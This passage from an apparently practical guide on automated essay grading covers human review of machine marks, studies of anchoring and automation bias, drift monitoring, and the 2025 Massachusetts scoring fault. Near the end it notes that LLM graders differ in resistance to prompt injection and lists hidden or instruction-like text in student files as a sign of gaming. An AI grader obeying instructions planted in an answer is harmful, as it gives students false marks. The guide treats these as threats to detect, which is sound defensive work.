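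The graduation test also shows why a boundary rule needs planning. Students took the test in March, but the state did not adopt the pass mark until 5 August and released results on 17 August, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). Nobody could have identified the students just below the pass mark before 5 August, which left only 12 days until the results came out. The spokesman therefore almost certainly used "borderline" to mean between two score points.

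Ohio, which has machine-marked all its state tests since 2018, puts more weight on checking the engine. According to the Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process*, both the engine and people mark the first 500 answers submitted, and people then mark 25% of answers throughout the test period. Checking the first 500 is a good way to catch a faulty installation before most answers arrive. But they are not a random sample, since schools that test early may differ from the rest. The document describes the 25% as verification and does not state how Ohio selects them or whose mark counts when the engine and a person disagree. In Texas, by comparison, people read only about 10% of answers as a random check, and they read others because something looked doubtful. Two states where people read a quarter of the answers can therefore give students quite different protection.

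Ohio also sends an answer to a person if the engine does not recognise aspects of it, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). Ohio generally requires at least 30% of an answer to be the student's own writing, which is stricter than Texas's rule on copying. An essay that is 75% copied could get a zero in Ohio but would not automatically get one in Texas.

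### Dividing 2,000 readings among 10,000 answers

Suppose 10,000 students each write one answer in a pass/fail exam, and the board can afford to have people read 2,000 of the answers. All the numbers here are invented. A "wrong result" is a pass that should be a fail, or the reverse.

| Group | Answers | Wrong marks | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 400 | 160 (40%) | 40 |
| Low confidence, near the pass mark | 300 | 90 (30%) | 45 |
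| Low confidence, elsewhere | 1,300 | 390 (30%) | 26 |
| High confidence, near the pass mark | 1,100 | 88 (8%) | 44 |
| High confidence, elsewhere | 6,900 | 552 (8%) | 14 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,280 | 169 |

Plan A sends all the unusual and low-confidence answers to people. Plan B sends the unusual answers, everything near the pass mark, and 200 answers drawn at random from the rest. If readers are always right, the plans do as follows:

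| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual answers read | 400 | 400 |
| Low-confidence answers read | 1,600 | 300, plus any in the random 200 |
| High-confidence answers read | 0 | 1,100, plus any in the random 200 |
| Wrong marks caught | 640 | 361 |
| Wrong results caught | 111 | 130 |

Reading 2,000 answers at random would catch only about 256 wrong marks and 34 wrong results, so either plan is clearly better. Plan A is better if every mark matters, as in a course where marks add up over a year, while Plan B is better if only whether a student passes matters, even though it leaves far more wrong marks uncorrected.

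Plan B also lets the board estimate roughly how many errors it has missed. About 23 of the 200 random answers should have wrong marks, so the board could estimate that 600 to 1,400 of the 8,200 answers in that group do. Under plan A, the 640 remaining errors are all in answers the engine scored confidently, and nobody knows how many there are. If 100 students far above the pass mark had inflated their marks with a trick that the engine scored confidently, plan A would find none of them, while plan B would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The board could get the same protection in plan A by moving 200 readings from low-confidence answers to a random sample, but it would then catch about 43 fewer wrong marks.

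Real readers also make mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong mark to 10% of unusual answers, 15% of low-confidence ones and 5% of the others. Plan A then reduces the number of wrong marks by 360 instead of 640, and plan B by about 208 instead of 361.

### What the readers cost

The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that Texas hired about 15,000 scorers in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, and saved about $9.8 million. The state had expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. People left nearly 7 million answers unread in the spring reading and writing tests alone, so even a saving of $20 million would be no more than about $3 for each unread answer, not counting the cost of the engine. Essays cost more than that for a person to score, and short answers cost less.

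At $3 an answer, the 2,000 readings in plan A cost $6,000, or about $17 for each wrong mark removed, allowing for readers' mistakes. Reading the other 8,000 answers would cost another $24,000 and remove 240 more wrong marks, at $100 each. A board may well find $100 too much to correct a practice mark but very little to correct a diploma. It should decide this openly, using its own figures, before it sets the number of readers.

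At the same price, having a person read all 56,000 of the unread third-grade essays that scored zero in Texas would cost about $170,000, and reading a random sample of 3,000 would cost about $9,000.

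## Keeping human reviewers independent of the machine

A second reader corrects a wrong mark only if they disagree with the automatic grader, and they are less likely to disagree if they have already seen its mark. One reason is anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. A teacher who would have given an essay 62 may give it 58 after seeing a 55, whether a person or the software gave the 55. The other reason is automation bias, which Bulut and colleagues define as excessive dependence on an automated system, even a flawed one. A busy teacher may trust the software and only skim the essay.

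### What markers do when they see a machine's mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of its five parts were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had. All the teachers then entered their own marks.

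When the right mark was 8, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the right mark was 2, the average errors were 1.9 points with a colleague's 5 and 1.8 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

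The size of the remaining error mattered more than the label. The mark of 5 was three points too high, and under either label the teachers' own marks were still too high by about 45 to 65% of that on average, even with the checklist in view. Anchoring may not explain all of this, since some teachers may have thought that one correct part out of five deserved more than a 2. Every teacher saw a mark, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment scheduled for autumn 2025, includes teachers who see no AI grade.

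On average, the Greek teachers were unwilling to let AI grade, yet they deferred to its harsh mark more than to a colleague's. "Distrust didn’t make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This greater deference to AI was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

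Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, did include a condition without AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Everyone judged 20 items in each of five formats, and in the four formats with AI, its label was wrong on 4 of the 20. The tutors did as follows:

| What the tutors saw | Wrong answers where the AI erred | Correct answers on all items | Seconds per item |
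|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 70% | 6.7 |
| AI label | 66% | 70% | 5.9 |
| AI label and highlighted words | 65% | 71% | 11.1 |
| AI label and written reasoning | 75% | 73% | 10.3 |
| All three | 72% | 73% | 11.9 |

The items that the AI got wrong were hard for the tutors too. They got 48% of these items right without AI and 34% when they saw the wrong label. The correct labels helped a little. Based on a rough calculation from the published averages, the tutors' accuracy on the other 16 items was 75% without AI and 79% with it. Because of this gain, their overall accuracy hardly changed, and a school that looked only at that figure would have missed the effect of the wrong labels.

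Written reasoning made the tutors more likely to accept a wrong label, so a grader that explains its marks is not necessarily easier to oversee. The people recruited online followed wrong labels even more often than the tutors. Participants spent a few seconds judging each short text, so the percentages may not apply to essays.

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), eleven teaching assistants on an American economics course marked real coursework essays against a detailed list of criteria. For each criterion, an LLM proposed "met" or "missing", highlighted the relevant sentences and drafted a comment. The assistants kept 88.7% of the LLM's judgements and changed the rest.

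Whether changing 11.3% of the LLM's judgements was enough depends on how many were wrong. An expert who checked 60 essays disagreed with the LLM on 15.4% of judgements. If the LLM was wrong that often across all the essays, the assistants left at least a quarter of its errors uncorrected, even if every change they made was right. The comparison is rough because the expert and the assistants did not judge the same set of essays.

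The assistants said the LLM was usually too strict, which they preferred because they might overlook a fault in work it had passed. The Greek results are consistent with that worry, since the gaps were larger after a generous mark than after a harsh one. A check on reviewers should therefore include marks that are too generous and marks that are too harsh.

### How much time review saves

In the economics course, marking took as long with the LLM as without it, although one assistant described using it as "much quicker". *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) similarly found no evidence that AI drafts reduced the time markers spent on feedback, though the drafts led them to give more and longer feedback. Markers spent some of that time proofreading and rewording the drafts.

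Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme. In the main experiment, people took an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from an LLM. An extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the increase. The people who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident in their answers.

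These results fit the earlier warning that review saves little time if teachers read every essay in full. If a school finds that proposed marks have cut marking time by 80%, it should check whether teachers are still reading the essays. Williamson similarly argues that it is difficult to add human review to national exams without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive.

In the labelling experiment, the LLM also appeared more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues compared it with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Similarly, a school can't measure an automatic grader's accuracy by how often teachers confirm its marks, which is why accuracy trials use blind marking.

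### Is human oversight a real safeguard?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests, he argues, that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

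Others see ineffective oversight as a problem of design. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can be effective if they have enough power to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. A teacher who has two minutes for each essay and sees only the total score lacks at least the relevant information.

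If a school would use the grader anyway, one can also reply to Green that an imperfect reviewer is better than none, since a teacher who catches half of the errors still helps the students whose marks are corrected. But if the school adopts the grader only because a teacher will check the marks, having a reviewer also exposes students to the errors that the teacher misses.

The marking studies support Green's second criticism more than his first. Reviewers are of some use, since they do correct machines, sometimes often. But none of these studies justifies assuming that reviewers catch most errors, and a rule that only requires a teacher's approval relies on that assumption. Green's demand for evidence in advance is reasonable, and a school can meet it by testing its reviewers as well as its grader.

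### Four ways to set the reviewer's task

The cheapest design is to have a person confirm or change a proposed mark. This exposes reviewers to anchoring and automation bias, and the errors that remain after review tend to follow the automatic grader's pattern. If the grader pulls marks towards the middle, for example, most of the students left with marks that are too low will still be the strongest ones. Lu and colleagues' software reduced one risk by leaving the final score blank, so a proposed mark could not become final just because nobody had acted.

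A second design highlights evidence but shows no mark. *Can AI assistance aid in the grading of handwritten answer sheets?* (Sil, Chaudhuri and Raman, 2024) tested this design with 17 graders in five university exams, using software that highlighted keywords the instructor had chosen. Graders took 31% less time per answer on average, and 23% less on long answers. The comparison left out answers in which the software searched for keywords but found none. If those were slow to mark, the real saving is smaller.

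Sil and colleagues suggest that keyword highlighting saved graders time by letting them read the sentences around the keywords instead of the whole answer. This could reward a student who lists the right terms without explaining them, but the study did not measure accuracy. Highlighting did not speed up marking on questions where graders had to follow the student's reasoning, so it is best suited to short factual answers.

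In a third design, a person marks first and then sees the machine's mark. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) tested this with 50 English essays by Chinese school students. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked the essays, then saw the machine's mark, confidence score and explanation, and could revise their own marks. The trainees' average QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the experienced teachers' from 0.71 to 0.77, though the experienced teachers' rise could be due to chance. The machine alone reached 0.73. The experienced teachers ended slightly above that, but the trainees would have done better to copy the machine's marks.

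With this order, the machine's mark cannot influence a reviewer's first judgement, but it can still influence the revision. The study did not measure how often people abandoned a correct mark because of a wrong machine mark. The software should lock and store the first mark so that staff can count such changes later. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text, also showed people the LLM's output only after their first judgement, and found that the output sometimes drew their attention to things they had overlooked.

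The fourth design keeps the human and AI marks separate and sends disagreements to a third reader. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes that a more senior academic act as the third reader when the two marks differ widely. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) likewise recommends using GPT as a second grader to flag inconsistencies. The third reader should mark the answer without seeing either mark, to avoid being anchored by them. People in Texas already work this way when they read answers that the scoring engine has marked.

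To compare the time needed, suppose a person takes 10 minutes to mark an essay and there are 1,000 essays. The machine gets 150 wrong and a person marking alone gets 100 wrong. On 30 essays both give the same wrong mark, so they disagree on 190. All these figures are invented except the 23% saving from highlighting, and the last column depends on the assumptions shown.

| Design | Assumption | Hours | Wrong marks left |
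|---|---|---|---|
| Person marks alone | No help from the machine | 167 | 100 |
| Confirm or change a proposed mark | 2 minutes each; reviewers correct a third of the machine's errors and spoil no right marks | 33 | 100 |
| Highlighted evidence, no mark | 23% less time; no effect on accuracy | 128 | 100 |
| Mark first, then see the machine's mark | 1 extra minute each; markers correct half of the 70 errors that only they made and abandon 12 right marks | 183 | 77 |
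| Mark blind, third reader for disagreements | Third reader takes 10 minutes and is right 80% of the time | 198 | 68 |

In this case, a reviewer who confirms the machine's proposed marks leaves as many errors as a person marking alone, and takes a fifth of the time. But all 100 remaining errors come from the machine, so they may fall mainly on one group of students, while a person's errors are more likely to be scattered.

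The two designs that start with an independent human mark require more work than ordinary marking but improve accuracy, so they suit exams where a wrong result is hard to undo. In this example, using a third reader takes 15 more hours than showing markers the machine's mark, and leaves nine fewer errors. The 30 shared errors remain in both designs because nothing flags them. A board can reduce the number of third readings by sending only wide disagreements to the third reader, but the smaller errors then remain.

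### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time to read each answer. A school can check whether they take it by timing teachers as they mark a sample without the machine's help, then comparing this with the time they spend on review. If marking an essay unaided takes ten minutes and the median review takes 40 seconds, reviewers cannot be reading most of the essays in full. The legal tests of human involvement described earlier also depend on what the reviewer actually does.

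Training should cover the errors that this grader made in the trial. Teachers can't work out where to look from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. If the grader marks strong essays too low, reviewers should practise on strong essays with marks that are too low, deciding on their own mark first and then comparing the two. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is developing training of this kind. The experiments discussed here did not test whether it works, so a school should measure how many errors reviewers catch before and after the training.

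Reviewers also need the authority to change a mark without justifying it to a manager. If changing a mark requires a written reason but confirming it takes one click, a tired reviewer has an incentive to confirm. The economics assistants responded to such differences. They rarely corrected the highlighted passages, which did not affect the result, but corrected the judgements they used for scoring. A board that wants reasons for its records can ask for a short note on every mark, or on a random sample of changed and unchanged marks. Managers can still check reviews by having someone else mark a sample blind.

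### Measuring vigilance with planted errors

The share of marks that reviewers change is a poor measure of how carefully they check. In the economics course, the assistants changed an average of 4.7 judgements per first draft on one assignment and 0.7 on the next. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to clearer criteria on the second assignment, which is plausible, but it could also happen if reviewers stopped looking closely.

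Staff can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors. They take answers to which several people have independently given the same mark, attach a wrong machine mark, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. English exam boards already monitor human examiners in a similar way, using pre-marked answers known as seeds. The planted marks should resemble the grader's real errors in size and direction, and some should fall near grade boundaries. Staff should also plant answers with correct marks, to find out how often reviewers change them to wrong ones. Reviewers should know that some answers are planted, but not which ones. Past answers are the safest choice, because their planted marks can never reach a current student.

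A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer's final mark is close to the agreed one. The school should decide in advance how close it must be. Many of the Greek teachers' marks would probably have failed this test, since raising a mark from 5 to 6 when the answer deserves 8 leaves most of the error.

Suppose reviewers catch 31 of 50 planted errors while reviewing 5,000 real answers:

Catch rate = 31 ÷ 50 = 62%

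With only 50 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 74%. The catch rate alone doesn't show how many errors remain, because that also depends on how many there were at the start. Suppose the reviewers also corrected 310 wrong marks among the real answers, and a blind second marking supported those corrections. If they caught real errors at the same rate as planted ones:

Errors at the start = 310 ÷ 0.62 = 500

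Errors left = 500 − 310 = 190

About 190 of the 5,000 answers (3.8%) would still have a wrong mark. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number could be anywhere from about 110 to 330. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 140 to 250.

The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose that 25 of the planted marks were too low and 25 too high, and reviewers caught 12 of the low ones and 19 of the high ones. If 240 of the 310 real corrections raised a mark and 70 lowered one, calculating each direction separately gives an estimate of 260 low marks and 22 high ones left uncorrected, or 282 in total. The overall catch rate gave too low an estimate because most of the real errors were low marks, which reviewers missed more often. With only 25 planted errors of each kind, the difference between the two catch rates could still be due to chance,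 so the school should plant more before it relies on the higher figure.

Planting 50 errors among 5,000 answers adds 1% to the reviewers' work, plus the time to prepare the errors. If ten reviewers share the work, each sees only about five planted errors. That is too few to judge individual reviewers, so the results are better used to judge the design of the task. If reviewers catch too few for the stakes, the school can give them more time or hide the machine's mark until they have entered their own, then plant a new set of errors to see whether the change helped.

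## Watching for faults and drift once the grader is in use

A trial shows how a grader marked one set of answers on one occasion. Later, students may write differently, a supplier may change the software, or a server may lose part of an answer before it reaches the grader. Staff therefore have to keep measuring the grader's performance while its marks count, and they should decide in advance which results will make them stop using it.

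### What to track

Monitoring relies mainly on two measures. The first is how closely the grader agrees with people who mark a random sample of live answers without seeing the grader's marks. The second is how much its marks change on a fixed reference set of a few hundred old answers, which it marks again at regular intervals. Because these answers never change, any change in their marks must come from the grader or the systems around it.

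| Measure | How often | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the reference set | Daily, and after any change to the software | The grader has changed |
| Number and length of answers received, compared with those submitted | Every batch | The system has lost or cut off some text |
| Agreement with people on the random sample | Daily for large falls, weekly for small ones | The grader, the students or the human markers have changed |
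| Distribution of marks, by task and student group | Weekly | The grader treats one task or group differently |
| Share of zeros, with automatic zeros counted separately | Daily | Lost text, a faulty rule or weaker students |
| Number of answers with each flag | Daily | Unfamiliar answers, or a flag that has stopped working |
| Large single disagreements with a person | Each case, the same day | A fault that affects only a few answers |

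A department that marks one assignment a term can run all of these once, before it releases the marks.

The team should submit the reference answers through the same page that students use. Feeding them directly to the grader would not test the systems that deliver answers to it. Unless it has been retrained, a scoring engine should return exactly the same marks every time, so even one changed mark is worth investigating. An LLM grader's marks vary a little from run to run, so the team first has to measure how much. Suppose the marks of about 16 of 200 reference answers normally change, and the average mark moves by less than 0.05 out of 10. If 70 marks change one morning and the average falls by 0.4, something is wrong.

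If agreement on live answers falls but the reference marks stay the same, the cause is probably the students or the human markers. Planted answers with agreed marks can show which. Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes this method on a state test that Rhode Island shares with Massachusetts. Planted answers made up 5% of the answers each person scored, and scorers could not tell them from ordinary ones. Supervisors voided the marks of anyone whose accuracy became unsatisfactory. The report's account of quality assurance for the scoring engine covers training, validation before use and the routing of doubtful answers, but does not mention a similar test during live scoring.

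Alarm limits should allow for chance variation. Suppose people mark 200 random answers a day and the usual exact agreement is 70%. An alarm set five percentage points below that would go off every two or three weeks even if nothing were wrong, and staff would soon ignore it. An alarm set ten points below would go off falsely only once in two or three years, but it would usually miss a real fall of five points. Pooling a week's 1,400 answers makes a five-point fall easy to see. It is therefore sensible to use the ten-point limit every day and the five-point limit every week.

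The interval between checks also determines how many answers have to be examined after a fault. If the grader passes the reference-set check on Monday morning and fails it on Tuesday morning, every answer marked in between is suspect. At 5,000 answers a day, that means 5,000 answers to examine, compared with up to 35,000 if the check is weekly.

### Daily reports and retraining in Texas

During the spring 2024 tests, the Texas Education Agency received four reports every day:

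- a routing report, with the number and share of answers sent to people by each route for each question, and the number of human marks returned so far;
- a performance report, comparing the engine with people on the random sample;
- a report on agreement for each of the three routes;
- a separate performance report on low-confidence essays.

The routing report is the only one of the four that can reveal drift before human marks come back, because the other three depend on those marks. Cambium set the cutoff for low confidence using earlier answers, so the share of live answers below it can differ from a tenth. If that share doubles on one question, this year's answers probably differ from those the engine learned from. The agency's description of the four reports does not mention a list of large single disagreements or a fixed reference set.

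The yearly retraining on live answers corrects for some drift. In spring 2024, the engine started the season trained to mark essays using answers from a field test two years earlier. A version retrained on the random sample from the first wave of students then marked every answer again. The daily figures produced during testing therefore described the earlier version, whose marks never became final. The agency wants human marks to come back faster so that retraining can happen earlier.

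Retraining can hide a change in human marking, because the engine learns to match its markers. If this year's markers are half a mark harsher than last year's, the retrained engine will be harsher too, and will agree with them as closely as before. Reviewers can detect this kind of change only by using answers whose marks were agreed in earlier years. Retraining also gives every answer two machine marks, one from each version of the engine. Listing the answers whose mark moved by two points or more would take little effort and would help reviewers choose which to check first.

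### When the supplier changes an LLM

A scoring engine changes when its operator retrains it, but an LLM grader can change without any action by the school. Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, which switches to the newest version, and a dated name, which keeps the same version until the supplier withdraws it. Choosing the dated name is called version pinning. Ordinary chatbot websites rarely offer this choice, and a company that sells a marking tool may replace the model inside it without telling customers. A school should ask for written confirmation of the exact version and for notice of any change.

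The marks from OpRaise's models hardly changed over five days, but that is little guide to how much they would change with a new model version. The differences in severity between Sunkavalli's 12 models are a better guide, although an update to one model would probably change marks less, since most of the 12 were different products. Despite these differences, the models' correlations with human marks were similar, so a school that monitored only correlation could miss a large change in severity.

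An update can change a grader's resistance to prompt injection as well as its accuracy. Models differ widely in this resistance, so a new version needs to go through the adversarial tests again as well as the accuracy trial. Testing agencies already retest new versions of conventional engines. ACT (2026), which runs an American college entrance exam, published a separate validation and a separate analysis of student groups for CRASE5, the new version of its essay engine.

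Even when the model version is pinned, the school's own prompt, the software that passes answers to the model and the way staff submit essays can all change. Kay and colleagues found that such changes can shift the average mark. Pinned versions also expire. The safest time to switch is between assessments, after both versions have marked the reference set and a sample of recent answers. If a switch comes halfway through an assignment, one version should mark the whole class again, or students with equal work may get different marks because of when they submitted it.

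### The Massachusetts error of 2025

Massachusetts tested automatic scoring extensively before adopting it. According to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), an engine re-marked nearly 400,000 student responses from 2018 and met the state's criteria on almost all measures. This was good evidence about how the engine applied the marking criteria, but it could not rule out a technical breakdown seven years later.

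In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some essays did not fit their marks and told the principal and district leaders. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays that seemed off by one and two points and re-rated a third from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated after the state learned of the problem, and the state said the issue was resolved in early August. Roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts, had wrong marks. That averages nearly ten essays per affected district, although the state described it as one or two students per district.

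Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* explains that in grades 3 to 8 the engine gives the first score and human scorers check its scores on 10% of essays. In grade 10, the engine and a person both mark every essay. The state also lets schools see early results and report problems. Massachusetts DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a set of training slides for schools, says that schools would receive about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8, so teachers could compare an essay with its mark only if it was in that half. The slides also list essays among the "hand-scored" items, which would give a teacher no reason to suspect that a machine had scored them.

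The state said that it learned of the fault during its discrepancy period, when districts can report problems with preliminary results. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) lists that period as 6 to 11 August, about three weeks after the teacher's discovery. The training slides gave missing results, wrong student numbers and wrong participation status as examples of problems to look for, but did not mention marks that look wrong for the essay. A teacher who had read the essays discovered the fault, and the formal procedure gave the district a way to report it.

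### Why the averages would not have moved

The three Lowell essays were off by an average of three points. Suppose that all 1,400 essays lost three points and that marks had a spread of 1.5:

Share affected = 1,400 ÷ 750,000 = 0.00187, or 0.19%

Fall in the average mark = 0.00187 × 3 = 0.0056

Change in SMD = 0.0056 ÷ 1.5 = 0.004

The usual limit for SMD is 0.15, about forty times as large. About 56,000 essays would have had to lose three points each for the SMD to reach that limit. Other summary figures would also change little, with QWK falling by about 0.004 and exact agreement by at most 0.19 percentage points.

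A random 10% sample would still contain about 140 of the faulty essays. Even if only one in three was off by more than two points, as in Lowell, staff would have nearly 50 large disagreements to find. The list would also include ordinary disagreements, so someone has to read the essays and look for what the strange ones have in common, such as the hour of marking or a missing second half. Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people mark 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results. Doubling the sample would include about 280 faulty essays, but 140 should be plenty to reveal the fault if someone examines the disagreements.

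Breaking down the results by batch could also help, because technical faults often affect answers that pass through the same server or arrive in the same hour. If all 1,400 faulty essays had been in one batch of 5,000, that batch's SMD would have moved by 0.56, far beyond the limit. Results by district would probably have shown a much smaller change, since the faulty essays were spread over many districts.

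The figure of 140 depends on the 10% being a random sample with two marks for each essay, which the Rhode Island report makes doubtful. Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education state that answers from Rhode Island and Massachusetts were pooled for scoring. For essays, the engine's mark was final for the 90% it marked with the most confidence, and experts marked the remaining 10%, so the process produced no pairs of human and machine marks. If Massachusetts essays went through the same process, nobody would have compared the engine's confident but wrong marks with human marks, and there would have been no disagreements to list. That is hard to reconcile with Massachusetts's description of a read-behind. An agency that reports checking 10% of answers should also state how it chooses them and whether it compares the human and machine marks.

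The Rhode Island rules also show how a technical fault could go unnoticed. A person reads the essay if the engine times out, encounters an unexpected character or has a system error. But if the essay field is empty, the system labels the answer blank and nobody reads it. An essay the software lost in transit would therefore look like one the student never wrote. This is only one possible explanation for a wrong zero, and it would not account for essays that were off by one or two points. Comparing each essay's length when submitted with its length on arrival would catch lost text without any human marking.

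### When zeros rise

A change in marks does not always mean the grader is faulty. Texas first used its automatic scoring engine on live tests in December 2023, and far more students got zeros on writing questions. Critics blamed the engine, but according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam.

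The explanation is plausible, because students who retake a test have usually done badly on it before. Suppose that 60% of retakers and 20% of first-time students deserve a zero. If the share of retakers rises from 30% to 70%, the share of zeros rises from 32% to 48%, even though the marking has not changed. But a grader that has become too harsh could produce the same rise, so the overall share of zeros is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

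Staff can separate the two explanations by comparing retakers only with earlier retakers, and first-time students with earlier first-time students. They can also have people mark a random sample without seeing the engine's scores. The sample must include automatic zeros, which Texas left out of its random sample in spring 2024. People will give about as many zeros as the engine if the students are weaker, but fewer if the engine is at fault. A wrong zero can also lead to another, because under the Texas criteria an essay with 0 for ideas also gets 0 for conventions, however good its grammar.

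### Checks after the results

Some faults appear only when staff can see everyone's answers. In 2026 Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 students after its annual review of reading tests, The Texas Tribune reported. The affected questions asked students to type a number, a word or a short phrase. The scoring engine had not marked these answers because it handles only longer ones. Content experts looked for answers that deserved credit but did not fit the original marking rules. The state agency gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" when the correct answer was "first".

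Students gained on 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed. The changes also raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency updated these ratings without waiting for appeals, which is fairer than correcting only the ratings of schools that complain. But it had already published preliminary ratings on 14 August, which an earlier review could have prevented. For questions of this kind, staff can list the most common rejected answers after the first day of testing and have an expert read the top 50. A few minutes' reading can correct thousands of marks, because everyone who typed the same answer gets the same decision.

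Texas also introduced an automatic second marking of essays in the 2025–26 school year. It applies to students whose total on the reading test falls within one point of the next performance level, as a San Antonio-area district explained in KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Another district, Northside, said the process affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The automatic marking helps students whose schools do not ask for re-marks. But like the rule the New Jersey union president proposed, it checks only for results that are too low. The agency said the review of typed answers would not lower any scores, so that review also corrects only scores that are too low.

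### Responding to a fault

A team that discovers a fault on results day will have little time to think, so it needs a written plan that names who can stop the grader. That person should be able to act without first proving the cause, because a faulty grader will produce more wrong marks if left running. If the grader turns out to be sound, stopping it for a day means some extra human marking.

1. Stop the grader and hold any results that have not gone out. Keep the answers, marks and logs exactly as they are, since restarting the software may destroy the evidence.
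2. Have people mark the urgent answers by hand, without seeing the machine's marks.
3. Find everyone the fault could have affected, starting from the last check that the grader passed.
4. Correct the marks and everything calculated from them, such as grades, places on courses and school ratings.
5. Notify students, schools and anyone else who received the wrong results.

The third step is the hardest, and it is practical only with good records. For each answer, the log should show the time, the server, the version of the grader and the text the grader received. If each essay takes five minutes to mark, marking the 1,400 affected Massachusetts essays by hand would take about 117 hours, and marking all 750,000 would take 62,500 hours. The contractor had the affected essays scored again, and it or the state also rechecked the distribution of marks in randomly selected batches. The recheck could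 reveal another large or concentrated fault, but it could easily miss a few hundred wrong marks scattered across many batches. It would be better to search for answers that share the suspected cause, then have people mark a random sample of the remaining answers.

Under Rhode Island's rules for human scorers, when a scorer's accuracy fails, supervisors can void all of that person's work from the affected period and send the answers to other scorers. If an automatic grader fails its reference set, the team should likewise void its marks from the affected period and have the answers regraded, even though many of the marks will turn out to be right. Before the grader returns to use, it should pass the reference set and a new sample of live answers. The team should also add some of the answers that exposed the fault to the reference set, to catch the fault quickly if it comes back.

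The team also needs a policy on marks that were too high. Leaving them alone is reasonable when students have already relied on them and nobody else loses out. If students are competing for a fixed number of places, each uncorrected mark may deprive another student of a place, so the board should correct these marks before it makes offers.

The team should tell students and schools about a fault whether or not the press has asked about it. In Massachusetts, the state's figures appeared in the press after NBC10, a Boston television station, had reported the problem. Each affected student should receive the old mark, the new mark, a plain explanation of the cause and a list of any decisions that may change. The team should also tell the other schools that their students were not affected, and explain how it established this.

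## Detecting and handling exploitation by students

Students share tricks that successfully exploit the grader, so many answers end up with the same odd feature, whereas a faulty server affects whichever answers pass through it. Staff can look for these shared features while the grader is in use, but almost all of them also have innocent explanations.

### Signals in live answers

| Signal | Check | Innocent explanations | Who should look |
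|---|---|---|---|
| Many answers share a template | Compare answers with one another and with model texts that circulate online | A structure taught in class; a shared textbook | A subject examiner, with the matching answers side by side |
| A mark out of line with a student's other work | Compare it with marks that people gave for supervised work | Real improvement; a favourite topic; illness during the earlier work | A teacher who knows the student |
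| Hidden or instruction-like text | Extract all the text in the file and compare it with what appears on screen | A note to the marker; an essay about AI; text copied from the assignment | A technician, then a marker |
| Sudden growth of one odd feature | Count the answers with that feature for each task and week | A new lesson or textbook; a changed question | The team that runs the grader, with a subject teacher |
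| Code written for the tests | Run the program on new inputs and read it if it fails them | A misunderstood task; a special case left over from debugging | A programming teacher |

A jump in one student's marks is the weakest of these signs, because honest marks vary too. Suppose 1,000 students write two essays each, the marks have a standard deviation of 10, and the two sets of marks correlate at 0.6. About 13 students will gain 20 marks or more on the second essay without exploiting the grader. A jump is a reason to read the essay, and it is stronger evidence if the essay has another odd feature.

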